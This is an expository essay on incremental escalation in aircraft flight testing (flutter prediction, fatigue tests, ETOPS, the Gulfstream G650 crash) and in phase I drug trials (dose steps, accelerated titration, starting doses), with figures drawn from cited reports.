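Few flight tests can show which method best predicts flutter speed, because teams normally stop before flutter and never learn the true speed. In April 2001, NASA avoided this problem by flying a small wing under an F-15 fighter until flutter destroyed it. The wing spanned 1.5 feet and weighed 2.66 pounds. At each test point, engineers recorded its response to turbulence for 30 seconds and to deliberate vibration for 60 seconds before the F-15 accelerated to the next point.

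The Mach number rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, then to 0.82. The wing fluttered and broke at Mach 0.83 (about 460 knots equivalent airspeed), only about 1% faster than the speed at the last damping reading.

Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, used the recordings to compare five methods. Four rely on flight data alone:

- Damping extrapolation fits a curve to the measured damping, as in the example above.
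- The envelope function tracks how quickly the response to a jolt dies away.
- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin combines the frequency and damping of two modes into one number, which reaches zero at flutter.
- The autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) method derives a similar margin from the response to turbulence.

The fifth method, the flutterometer, starts from a theoretical model of the wing. Engineers compare the model's predicted response with the measured one and allow enough error in the model to cover the difference. The flutterometer then calculates the lowest speed at which flutter could occur if the model is wrong by up to that amount.

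Lind first made separate predictions for each Mach number, using measurements from three altitudes. The table gives some of the results in feet per second:

| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Envelope function | Zimmerman–Weissenburger | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 732 | none | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.65 | none | none | none | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
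| 0.80 | 882 | 884 | 870 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

"None" means the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary speed, much as the levelling-off curve in the earlier example never reaches zero. At Mach 0.65, the only flight-data method that produced an answer predicted flutter at almost four times the reference speed.

The flutterometer looks much better than the other methods, but the comparison is partly circular. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the reference speeds at other Mach numbers come largely from a model of the wing, and the flutterometer also starts from a model. The fairest test is at Mach 0.80, where the flutterometer was about 2% too low and three of the four other methods were 1 to 2% too high. Overestimating is more dangerous because the wing can flutter before it reaches the predicted speed, and at 460 knots a 1% error is almost 5 knots.

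Lind then repeated the predictions after each test point, using all the data so far, as a team would during a real test. Below 350 knots, the flight-data methods produced scattered estimates or none. Above 350 knots, they converged on the true speed of 460 knots. Damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin did particularly well. The flutterometer's estimate fell slightly after the first test point and then did not change. It was below the true speed throughout.

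The measured damping explains the difference. It showed no trend towards flutter until about 350 knots, three-quarters of the way to the speed at which the wing broke, so no curve fitted to the earlier readings could have predicted the flutter. In addition, only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping estimate, because the mode that later fluttered barely responded at the other six.

#### Changing methods as speed rises

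Lind suggests using the flutterometer's cautious estimate at low speeds, then relying more on the flight-data methods as the aircraft approaches that estimate. Flight data alone would give no trustworthy limit early on, while a team using only the flutterometer would either stop before reaching speeds that are still safe or go past its estimate with no better guide to the remaining margin.

While the aircraft is far below the cautious estimate, long steps lose little, because extra readings there would provide almost no information about flutter. Closer to the estimate, the team needs at least three readings from the range where damping has begun to fall, which is the minimum for fitting a simple curve. If damping starts to fall at 350 knots and flutter begins at 460, steps of 20 knots provide readings at 350, 370 and 390, the last of them 70 knots before flutter. With steps of 50 knots,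 the third reading comes at 450, only 10 knots before flutter. The team therefore needs to shorten the steps before the readings look worrying.

The evidence for this plan comes from one very small wing. The flutterometer's estimate also depends on the model including the mode that will flutter, since allowing for errors in the wrong modes would not make the estimate conservative. Lind still advises extreme caution at high speed.

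### Three recent programmes

#### The X-56A

NASA tested similar methods on a complete aircraft in 2018 and 2019. The X-56A is a 525-pound uncrewed aircraft with wings flexible enough to flutter within its normal speed range. An automatic control system moves flaps on the wings to suppress the flutter, so the team could fly faster than the speed at which it would naturally begin.

*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes flight tests in which the team increased speed from 60 knots in steps of 10 knots. They switched to steps of 5 knots once the predicted flutter speed was within 10 knots of the fastest speed already cleared. At each speed, they gave the outer flaps a quick jolt, estimated the damping from the response, and continued only if the damping was above 4% with the control system on. Under the same rule, the team in the earlier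 example would have stopped at 440 knots.

The predictions used the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin and followed the pattern Lind had found. They were far off at low speeds but within 1 knot of the true flutter speed once the aircraft was within 10 knots of it. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and at 114 with a lot, and the team continued to 120.

To confirm that the control system was preventing flutter, the team briefly froze the flaps in flight. They increased the length of the freeze in steps, as they did the speed, from one oscillation to three or four. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the vibration came close to the test limits by the third oscillation, and the team did not take the freeze tests any further. Without the control system, a 5-knot step could have taken the aircraft from stable flight to dangerous vibration.

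A build-up in speed cannot start below the speed the aircraft needs to fly. Lockheed Martin lost its own X-56A on the first takeoff with the flexible wings, before it could test them in flight.

#### The XB-1

Boom Supersonic built the XB-1 to try out technology for a supersonic airliner. It did not expect flutter, and tested mainly to confirm that there was none. Boom Supersonic's *XB-1 Live Blog Flight Test Program* (2024) gives these test points for its flutter excitation system, a device that vibrates the structure in flight:

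| Flight | Date in 2024 | Excitation at | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 October | Mach 0.60 | Mach 0.69 |
| 6 | 25 October | Mach 0.65 | Mach 0.67 |
| 7 | 5 November | Mach 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 | Mach 0.82 |

These steps do not shrink, which is reasonable when the team expects no flutter speed ahead. The pace depended partly on equipment. The company first used the device on flight 4 but had to repair it before collecting more data at Mach 0.60, and a weak GPS signal on flight 6 prevented the team from doing more.

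The aircraft reached Mach 0.87 on 13 December and Mach 0.95 six days later, according to Boom Supersonic. This increase was larger than the earlier spacing between excitation points, although engineers generally consider flutter most critical near the speed of sound. However, the top speeds do not show how many intermediate points the pilot flew.

The next flight, in January 2025, went no faster than Mach 0.95. Its main purpose was to reach a dynamic pressure of 383 knots equivalent airspeed, higher than the team expected on the first supersonic flight at Mach 1.1, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boom XB-1 test aircraft edges toward sound barrier ahead of supersonic flight* (2025) explains. The XB-1 had therefore already experienced that much force from the air when it broke the sound barrier on 28 January. Raising one variable at a time reduces the effect of each step and makes it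 easier to find the cause of any problem.

#### The X-59

The same distinction makes the X-59's fast progress in 2026 look less abrupt. After the aircraft reached Mach 0.95, the team went back to flying lower and slower. NASA (2026) describes 15 flights between March and a review in late May, before the block of supersonic flights. The aircraft then went from Mach 1.1 to Mach 1.4 in a week.

In a standard atmosphere, dynamic pressure is about 7% lower at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet than at Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet. The apparently large step to Mach 1.4 therefore did not put more force from the air on the structure, although the higher Mach number could still change how the air flowed around it. The smaller step in Mach number, from 0.95 at 43,000 feet to 1.1 at 43,400 feet, raised dynamic pressure by about 30%.

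According to NASA, the X-59 had shown no unexpected instability or excessive vibration by its 25th flight, on 21 August. Much of the testing after Mach 1.4 covered other combinations of speed and altitude. An aircraft that flies safely at its highest speed may still be unsafe at a lower speed at some altitudes. Dose-escalation trials seldom need such tests, because investigators usually raise only one variable.

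### Clearance in the control room or between flights

In the 1930s and 1940s, engineers usually worked out the damping by hand after landing, and some flew on board to do it during the test. Radio links later let them follow the test from the ground, which put fewer people at risk. By the 1950s, teams commonly held a steady speed, analysed the response and cleared the aircraft for the next speed in the same flight. Computers have since made damping estimates faster and more detailed.

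Clearing points from the control room during a flight saves many flights. If one flight has time for five test points, 20 points take four flights. If engineers have to analyse each point after landing before they clear the next, the same 20 points take 20 flights, and the aircraft has to be prepared for each one. The vibration itself takes little time. The F-14 fighter needed 489 frequency sweeps, but at 15 seconds each, that is only about two hours in total.

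Analysis between flights gives engineers time to clean up noisy data, try several prediction methods and correct the model. Kehoe cites advice to estimate damping for the next test point between flights. This seems most worthwhile near the predicted flutter speed, where a small error matters most and few points remain. At low speeds, a quick estimate in the control room is usually enough if the vibration was strong enough to excite the important modes.

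Many teams do some of both. On XB-1's seventh flight, engineers presumably checked the response at Mach 0.70 before the pilot went on to 0.75 and 0.80. The X-56A team estimated damping during flight but calculated the control system's safety margins afterwards. Schaefer and colleagues report that they also projected those margins to the next speed and retuned the control system if the current or projected margin was too small.

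Neither approach protects the aircraft while it is accelerating between points. Kehoe wanted computers to estimate damping continuously, which would provide protection during acceleration and remove the need to pause at each speed. The X-59 team has a "real-time digital twin" that compares flight data with simulated predictions. The comparison could reveal a faulty model sooner, but it would protect against flutter during acceleration only if it detected a loss of damping early enough for the pilot to slow down.

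## Delayed effects in aircraft

Flutter appears within seconds, but metal fatigue builds up over thousands of flights, so an aircraft can pass every flight test and still break up in service years later. Other dangers appear in the recorded data immediately, but people recognise them only after analysing it properly.

### Metal fatigue

Every flight pressurises the cabin and bends the wings. This repeated stress starts tiny cracks, which grow a little with each flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) that cracks can start in many similar places at once, such as along a row of rivets, and are usually too small at first for inspectors to find reliably. Together they can leave the structure too weak, a condition called widespread fatigue damage. The FAA considers this inevitable unless someone modifies or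 replaces the affected parts.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made changes to address every cause they could think of, and flights resumed after about ten weeks. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a used Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including about 1,200 real ones. The Comet lost near Elba had made only 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples only 900.

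Before the accidents, De Havilland had tested part of a Comet cabin, and it had lasted more than 16,000 cycles (simulated flights). But engineers had already used the same part for a strength test at about twice the normal pressure. This stretched the metal where the stress was highest, which made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in a new Comet. The FAA still warns that unusually high loads can slow or temporarily stop crack growth in a test.

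### Testing ahead of the fleet

Manufacturers now run full-scale fatigue tests, in which machines repeatedly load an airframe to imitate years of flights. In *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), the FAA began to require evidence from such tests that a new type of airliner would not develop widespread fatigue damage during its planned life. The FAA had first proposed that manufacturers finish the test before certification. After one manufacturer objected that this was not normally possible, the FAA agreed to certify an airliner before the test was finished, on two conditions.

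Section 25.571(b) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to have an approved plan for completing the fatigue test. Until the test is complete, no aircraft of that type may exceed a number of cycles "equal to ½ the number of cycles accumulated on the fatigue test article". The FAA kept this wording when it revised the section in 2010. The revision also requires the manufacturer to set a "limit of validity", the total number of flights or flying hours beyond which no aircraft of the type may operate.

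Suppose that the busiest airliner makes 1,600 flights a year and that the manufacturer wants a limit of 32,000 flights, or 20 years. The FAA recommends testing for at least twice the limit, which here means 64,000 cycles. If the test article has completed 4,000 cycles when the airliner enters service, and adds 20,000 a year, the numbers are:

| Years in service | Cycles on the test article | Flights allowed | Flights by the busiest airliner |
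|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 44,000 | 22,000 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 4,800 |

If the test stopped on the day the airliner entered service, the busiest aircraft would reach its limit after 15 months. But if the test adds at least 3,200 cycles a year, twice the number of flights the busiest aircraft makes, no aircraft will reach the limit. The FAA advises manufacturers to complete enough testing by certification to support at least a year of safe operation.

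A test article that ages faster than the fleet replaces the wait for delayed effects. In this example, it has undergone the equivalent of 40 years of flying by the time the oldest airliner has been in service for three years. It is like a sentinel participant who finishes the whole course of a drug before anyone else gets far into it, except that a failure of the test article injures nobody.

The manufacturer also gets time to fix problems found in the test. Suppose the structure becomes too weak after 30,000 cycles in the test. The busiest airliner will have made about 2,100 flights by then. If inspectors cannot reliably find the cracks, the FAA suggests modifying or replacing the part at a third of the tested life, or 10,000 flights. The manufacturer therefore has almost five years to design a repair and fit it to the busiest aircraft.

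#### Why the limit is only half

Airframes of the same design do not all last equally long. The FAA treats the life of a single test article as the average for the type, so without a safety factor, about half the fleet could develop the damage before reaching the limit.

A factor of two may not be enough. The tested Comet survived 3,057 cycles, and both of the lost aircraft broke up before reaching half that number, 1,528. A factor of three would have grounded one of them in time, but not the other. Modern airliners have more protection, because engineers design them to survive some cracking and inspectors look for it. Even so, the FAA accepted in 1998 that testing for two lifetimes cannot ensure a fleet will stay free of widespread damage.

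One critic of the 1998 rule argued that fatigue tests had never predicted widespread damage that later became a problem in service. The FAA disagreed but gave no example, and called the tests "indispensable, although admittedly incomplete". They seem worth the price, which the FAA estimated at $87.5 million for a 162-seat airliner, or $87,500 per aircraft in a fleet of 1,000. But a fatigue test reveals little about slow corrosion, because a machine can speed up the flights but not the years of exposure. Manufacturers deal with corrosion mainly through inspections that have worked on earlier aircraft.

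### Twin-engine flights far from airports

Engine reliability also takes time to establish, because engines rarely fail in flight. If one of an airliner's two engines fails over an ocean, the pilots have to reach an airport using the other engine. Regulators therefore limit how far these aircraft may fly from a suitable airport, and have raised the limit in steps as engines improved.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces limits on how far airliners may fly from a landing field back to 1936, when operators had to show that there were usable fields at least every 100 miles. In 1953 the basic limit became 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. Under the scheme known as ETOPS, originally short for "extended twin-engine operations", the FAA began to allow up to 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and, for some North Pacific flights, 207 in 2000. These steps multiplied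 the limit by 2, 1.5 and 1.15.

The limit for each new type of aircraft can also rise in stages. On the traditional route that Boeing (2018) describes, an airliner enters service with a limit of 75 or 90 minutes. The limit can rise to 120 minutes after about 12 months of operating experience, and to 180 after about 12 more. For flights beyond 180 minutes, the FAA considers only airlines that already have 180-minute approval for the same combination of aircraft and engine.

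For a limit of up to 120 minutes, the FAA requires more than a year without an accident. The world fleet must normally average no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over 12 months, or one every 20,000 hours. Unless the rate is already 0.02 or lower, the manufacturer must also list corrective actions.

At the higher rate, a twin-engine aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year would have one shutdown every two and a half years on average. Twenty such aircraft would have about eight shutdowns in one year, enough for a rough estimate. Fleet size therefore matters as much as the length of the wait.

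The required shutdown rates also show how more reliable engines can make up for longer diversions. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing the second one on the way to an airport is roughly the shutdown rate multiplied by the flying time. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the risk is about 1 in 10,000 for a two-hour diversion, and at 0.02 it is about 1 in 17,000 for a three-hour diversion. The true risk is higher, because contaminated fuel or a maintenance mistake can affect both engines.

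Service experience is unusually informative here because an engine is about as likely to fail one hour from an airport as three. Airlines can therefore use routes near airports, where a failure is easier to survive, to learn how often engines fail. A low dose of a drug is less informative because the chance of harm changes with the dose. But routes near airports do not test everything. Cargo fire suppression equipment, for example, works only for a limited time, so airlines have to check that it will last for the longest diversion.

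Manufacturers can now skip the intermediate steps if they provide enough other evidence of reliability. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, Boeing persuaded the FAA in 1990 that it could deliver an aircraft ready for 180-minute flights, and the Boeing 777 became the first to enter service with that approval. European regulators were more cautious, which was reasonable because tests before delivery can reveal a weak engine part but not how well airlines will maintain the aircraft.

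### The Gulfstream G650

Fatigue tests and service experience both allow for effects that take time to occur. When a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test in April 2011, the effect involved had already occurred twice, and Gulfstream had the measurements it needed to explain it.

On 2 April, at Roswell in New Mexico, the crew were testing takeoffs with one engine reduced to idle to simulate an engine failure. As the aircraft left the ground, its right wing stalled, losing lift because air no longer flowed smoothly over it. The wingtip hit the runway, and the aircraft slid into a concrete structure and caught fire. Both pilots and both engineers on board died.

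The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. As the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) explains, a wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and this angle is smaller close to the ground. Gulfstream had underestimated the difference. On two earlier flights, the aircraft had suddenly rolled to the right just after takeoff, and the pilots had recovered:

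| Flight | Result | Team's explanation at the time | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 16 November 2010 | Rolled 8° | Pilot had raised the nose too far | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| 132, 14 March 2011 | Rolled 8° | Sideways disturbance, with a stabilising system switched off | 13° | 11.0° |
| 153, 2 April 2011 | Crashed | – | 13.1° | 11.2° |

After flight 88, the team repeated the test immediately, and this time it went well. After flight 132, the pilots at first thought the aircraft had stalled, and the lead flight test engineer worried that it had. But he and a senior test pilot ruled out a stall because the measured angle, 11.5°, was below the predicted stall angle. The prediction was wrong, and the pilots' first impression was evidence of that.

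The stall warning relied on the same kind of prediction. Earlier in March, engineers had raised the angle that triggered it, because warnings were interrupting the tests. On the last flight it was set to 12.3°, so the wing stalled before the pilots were warned. The old setting, equivalent to 11.6°, would also have been too high.

#### Pressure to continue

The team also struggled to keep the takeoff speed down to its target, which was low because Gulfstream had promised customers that the G650 could use a 6,000-foot runway. The aircraft kept exceeding the target, and the team kept adjusting how the pilot raised the nose without asking whether the target was wrong. On the run before the crash, the aircraft was 9 knots too fast. On the next run, the pilot left out a pause at 9° nose-up, and the wing stalled. Gulfstream later raised the target speed for these conditions from 135 to 150 knots.

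Data from November could have shown that the targets were too low. But the lead engineer had to analyse these data while planning and running the next tests. He finished a draft report about a week before the crash, and the group that set the target speeds did not review it until a month afterwards.

During the final day's tests, the team was concentrating on speed, and nobody on the ground had the job of checking the nose angle against its safety limit. One engineer on the ground twice reported that the angle was high, and the lead engineer and the pilot dismissed her concern. This happened even though the tests looked like a careful build-up, with small changes and a discussion after each run.

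Gulfstream wanted certification by the end of September 2011. Two days before the crash, the FAA wrote that the company's schedule reflected "a pace that has proven to be unrealistic". One director told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then slow down. Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure had contributed to the accident, but conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. Gulfstream had analysed similar events thoroughly in earlier programmes, so the NTSB reasonably concluded that schedule pressure probably contributed to the poor analysis of the two rolls. But the earlier events also differed in that they happened on certification flights, in which the FAA took part, and one had damaged a wingtip.

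#### Waiting and understanding

A longer interval between tests would not have been enough. The first roll came immediately after takeoff, and Gulfstream then had 137 days to work out why. The team paused one-engine takeoff tests after the second roll, but only until the stabilising system was working again. The Comets were similarly grounded between the two accidents, but the airline resumed flights before anyone knew the cause.

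For harm that takes time to appear, testers can estimate the onset lag and wait it out. When the data already exist, they have to add the time it takes someone to understand them. The number of further steps before the testers recognise the danger is then roughly

(onset lag + time to understand the data) / interval between steps.

In Rennes, the investigators would have received the missing blood results if they had waited for the laboratory. At Gulfstream, nobody was doing the necessary analysis, so no interval between steps would have been long enough to understand the data. A longer interval would have reduced the number of steps without making any of them safer.

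The NTSB cites a better rule from the US Naval Test Pilot School, which is to stop testing after an unexpected result until someone has analysed and explained it. This rule would probably have prevented the crash, but only if someone outside the test team had checked the explanation, because both times the team thought it had explained the result. Several senior managers did not know about the rolls.

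Such a stop is hard to accept under a deadline because nobody can say in advance how long it will last. In this case it would almost certainly have saved time. Gulfstream suspended its takeoff and landing performance tests until the end of 2011, and the G650 was certified in September 2012, almost a year late.

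## What small steps cost

Testers facing deadlines like Gulfstream's are tempted to hurry because careful escalation is slow. Every extra dose level in a trial needs its own participants and waiting period, and every extra test point takes flying time.

### Dose levels and weeks

To get from a starting dose to a target dose, investigators need about

log(target dose / starting dose) / log(step ratio)

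steps. Each step adds a wait. Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues (2023), in *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection*, collected data from 12 drug companies on 92 cancer drugs in tablet or other small-molecule form. The companies tested 5.3 dose levels on average before they reached the maximum tolerated or recommended dose, and each level took an average of 9.3 weeks. Escalation therefore lasted almost a year.

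At that pace, with three patients at each level, a trial that raises the dose 100-fold would need:

| Size of each step | Steps | Dose levels | Patients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-log (3.16 times) | 4 | 5 | 15 | 47 weeks |
| Doubling | 7 | 8 | 24 | 74 weeks |
| 40% | 14 | 15 | 45 | 140 weeks |
| 33% | 16 | 17 | 51 | 158 weeks |

This trial needed 27 more patients and 84 more weeks with steps of 33% than with doublings. If waiting costs $5,000 a day, in line with Zhou and Ji's estimate, 84 weeks come to about $2.9 million, and a company with a successful drug would probably lose far more from delayed sales.

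Most investigators avoid the worst drawbacks of small steps by starting with large ones. They can also treat fewer patients at the low doses, but this doesn't necessarily shorten the trial.

### Accelerated titration

Simon and colleagues tested both ideas in 1997. They first built a model of how badly a patient reacts to each course of chemotherapy:

toxicity score = log(current dose + *α* × total of earlier doses) + patient's sensitivity + day-to-day variation.

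If *α* is zero, earlier doses do not matter. Three cut-offs turn the score into a grade: 0–1 (none or mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (dose-limiting) or 4 (unacceptable). The model was fitted to 20 real trials of nine drugs, and 1,000 trials were then simulated from each fit under four designs.

Design 1 was the usual approach, with three to six patients at each dose. In the other three, investigators begin with a fast phase, treating one patient per dose until side effects appear, and then switch to design 1. They also raise the dose for a patient who had at most mild side effects in the previous course. In design 3, only side effects from a patient's first course can end the fast phase, while in design 4 side effects from any course can.

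| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of patients | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Worst side effect was mild, or none | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Worst side effect was grade 3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Worst side effect was grade 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of patients with grade 3 or 4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |

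All four designs were about equally good at finding the maximum tolerated dose.

Most of the reduction in patients came from treating one person at a time instead of in larger cohorts. Design 2 did this with the same 40% steps as design 1 and needed 15 fewer patients. But it needed slightly more cohorts, because it sometimes overshot and had to come back down, so it would save no time where patients are easy to find. The doublings in designs 3 and 4 did reduce the number of cohorts, so the main effect of small steps is to make a trial take longer.

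Simon and colleagues saw no real advantage in design 3 over design 4. Compared with design 1, design 3 had about five fewer patients with mild or no side effects for each additional patient with a grade 3 or 4 reaction. Design 4 had about nine fewer, so it is worth checking later courses before doubling the dose again.

Most of the patients whom these designs spare from a low dose never join the trial, so they don't get a better dose instead. Designs 1 and 3 both had about 17 patients with at least moderate side effects, but more of the side effects in design 3 were severe. Whether the 19 people left out gain anything depends on whether they can join another trial. Patients who join under design 3 face a much higher risk than under design 1 but have a better chance of a useful dose.

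Faster escalation was also more dangerous for some drugs than the averages show. In 12 of the 20 sets of simulations, designs 2 and 4 added at most one patient with a grade 4 reaction, but in three sets, all with a very steep dose-response curve, they added more than three.

Raising the dose within the same patient accounted for some of the extra harm. Without these increases, design 3 caused 3.2 grade 4 reactions per trial instead of 4.3, but the number of patients with mild or no side effects rose from 3.9 to 6.5. Giving up the increases seems a reasonable trade if the drug might cause cumulative harm. Allowing them can also work well. Le Tourneau and colleagues' 2009 review describes a first trial of the cancer drug ixabepilone in which every patient eventually received the recommended dose because investigators could raise each patient's dose during the trial. The review warns that such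 increases can also hide cumulative toxicity, since a late reaction might come from the latest dose or from all the doses together.

### Faster designs in real trials

In the simulations, every patient stays for three courses, but real patients often leave sooner. Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated titration designs*, therefore reviewed 36 published trials that had used these designs, with 911 patients in total. Freidlin and Rubinstein had helped to develop the designs. The fast phase took the dose past the recommended level in only four trials, and one patient died of toxicity during that phase. The three researchers judged the safety acceptable.

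Across the trials as a whole, 13 patients (1.4%) died of known or suspected toxicity, compared with about 0.5% in a review of early cancer trials that Dancey and colleagues cite. The two figures may use different definitions, and 13 deaths are too few to show that the design was responsible. But Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that a fast start may expose later patients to doses further above the recommended one, and any resulting deaths would not be counted in the fast phase.

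Investigators had also chosen fairly safe drugs for these trials, typically from familiar chemical classes, and many made the rules stricter. Nineteen trials changed the dose steps after the fast phase, mostly from 40% to 15–30%. Dancey and colleagues advise small steps for a drug that may cause severe, irreversible or fatal organ damage, particularly if the dose-response curve is steep.

Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, compared designs across 84 trials of targeted cancer drugs. In all three main groups, an average of 19 to 23 patients received a dose below the maximum tolerated dose. At first sight the faster designs saved nobody from a low dose, but they had further to climb:

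| Design | Trials | Median number of dose levels | Average ratio of maximum tolerated dose to starting dose | Average number of patients above the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 41 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Accelerated titration | 35 | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| Continual reassessment method, modified | 6 | 10 | 30 | 4 |

With modified Fibonacci steps and three patients per dose, a trial that raises the dose 9-fold treats about 15 patients below the maximum, and one that raises it 22-fold treats about 24. Accelerated titration may therefore have needed about nine fewer patients per trial, roughly half the reduction the simulations suggest. This estimate is rough because the ratios varied from 1 to 216 and investigators chose the design to suit the drug. Only 20 of the 84 trials reported how long they took, so we can't tell from them how much time the faster designs saved.

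*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of 256 trials from 2020 to 2022, found that about 74% still used the slower method, the 3+3 rule.

### Very low starting doses

A low starting dose adds levels at the bottom of the range, where patients have least to gain. This is a particular problem for drugs that activate the immune system. After the TGN1412 trial, regulators advised sponsors to consider starting such drugs at the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports that sponsors chose the starting dose this way for 14 of 17 antibodies that bind T cells to cancer cells.

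*Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection* (Saber, 2023) presents a preliminary FDA analysis that used a simple model to calculate starting doses for 30 such drugs and compared them with doses people had already received in trials. The calculated doses were 150 to 36,000 times lower for antibodies with a single target. For drugs that engage T cells through a protein called CD3, they were 4 to 600 times lower when the calculations were based on suitable laboratory tests.

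Covering a 600-fold range takes about nine doublings, and a 36,000-fold range takes about 15. If each dose level took nine weeks, covering the larger range would take almost three years.

Information about similar drugs could allow a higher starting dose and so fewer steps, as the cancer drug pembrolizumab shows. Saber's model gave a starting dose of 0.263 mg, about 760 times, or six threefold steps, below the recommended 200 mg. When the team instead based the calculation on the blood concentration of a related drug in patients, with a tenfold safety margin, the starting dose was about 16 mg, fewer than three threefold steps below 200 mg. The team could not test this approach on CD3 drugs because it found no sufficiently similar group of them.

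Mistakes are also most dangerous with CD3 drugs. By Saber's standard of a threefold margin, 43% of the calculated starting doses for these drugs were too close to a dose people had received, or above it. This happened mostly when the team used average laboratory test results without checking whether the tests were relevant. The low starting doses therefore look excessively low for many antibodies, but much less so for immune-activating drugs as a class.

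Starting at a low dose does not have to require many patients. In the trial reported in *CEA-CD3 bispecific antibody cibisatamab with or without atezolizumab*, the starting dose was 0.052 mg and the highest fixed dose was 600 mg, more than 11,000 times the starting dose. The investigators treated one patient at a time up to 2.5 mg, a 48-fold increase, and then enrolled larger cohorts.

#### Starting higher

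Jessen and colleagues examined a more direct way to save time, which is to change the starting dose. Sponsors of small-molecule cancer drugs usually set it by dividing a toxic animal dose by 6 or 10. They could instead start at the human equivalent of the highest dose that caused no adverse effects in animals, without a further safety factor. Jessen and colleagues could calculate this dose for 66 of the 92 drugs, and starting there would have saved an average of 2.3 dose levels, or 21.4 weeks.

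For 12 of the 66 drugs, however, the first patients would have received more than the maximum tolerated or recommended dose. The excess was less than threefold for eight of these drugs and about 20-fold for one. By contrast, earlier reviews that Jessen and colleagues cite found the actual starting dose too high in at most 4% of trials.

The average saving also leaves out these 12 drugs, for which investigators would have had to lower the dose. The proposal would have given a tolerable starting dose for 39 of the 42 drugs whose sponsors had used the standard methods, but it looks worse for drugs whose sponsors had chosen another, often more cautious, method. Jessen and colleagues all worked for drug companies, which would benefit from shorter trials, but their figures reasonably support higher starting doses when nothing about the drug calls for special caution.

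### Who bears the cost

Patients who join a cancer trial early are the most likely to get too little of the drug. According to the 2009 review by Le Tourneau and colleagues, more than half of 21 trials that used the 3+3 rule to test drugs that were later approved had at least six dose levels. The temozolomide trial had 15 levels for 51 patients.

It is hard to say how much these patients lose. Simon and colleagues point out that most people in early trials would not have benefited even at the maximum tolerated dose. Counting patients with mild or no side effects as undertreated may also exaggerate the problem, because a targeted drug can work at a dose that causes little toxicity. Healthy volunteers cannot be undertreated, so small early steps only take up more of their time.

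Later patients may lose more. Suppose that one new cancer drug in 20 succeeds, and that a successful drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year. Making a successful drug available 21.4 weeks sooner would prevent about 410 more deaths, or about 21 for every drug tested. That benefit is large compared with the few extra severe reactions that a faster trial might cause. But it is real only if dose escalation is what delays the drug, and trial participants would bear the risk while later patients benefit. A death caused by escalating too fast could also delay or end the development of a good drug.

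Sponsors pay for the extra weeks, so they gain from a shorter trial. Later patients partly share that interest, but a sponsor also saves money by finishing sooner when the drug is useless. An ethics committee therefore has good reason to ask who would benefit from a larger step.

### Flying hours

The F-35 fighter shows how much testing a complicated aircraft can need. According to the U.S. Navy's *F-35 Completes Comprehensive Flight Test Program* (2018), the F-35's development tests took more than 11 years and included over 9,200 flights, 17,000 flying hours and 65,000 test points, without a mishap. That is about seven test points per flight and almost four per hour.

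Only some of these points were steps towards a higher speed or load. The programme covered three versions of the aircraft, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *F-35 military aircraft completes comprehensive SDD phase flight tests* lists more than 1,500 vertical landing tests and 183 weapon release tests.

AIN's *F-35 Program Completes Last Developmental Test Flight* (2018), citing the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the development phase cost more than $60 billion, 50% more than predicted in 2001. This total covers more than flight testing, so dividing it by the flying hours, which gives about $3.5 million an hour, greatly overstates the cost of the tests. Average spending over those 16 years was about $10 million a day. If even a tenth of that continues while a programme waits, a month's delay costs $30 million.

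That gives programmes a strong reason to clear test points from the control room during a flight. A tenth of the F-35's test points would have taken 6,500 flights if each point had needed its own flight, instead of about 930. Better predictions can also save flights, for example if a tool such as the flutterometer shows that the team can safely take longer steps at low speed.

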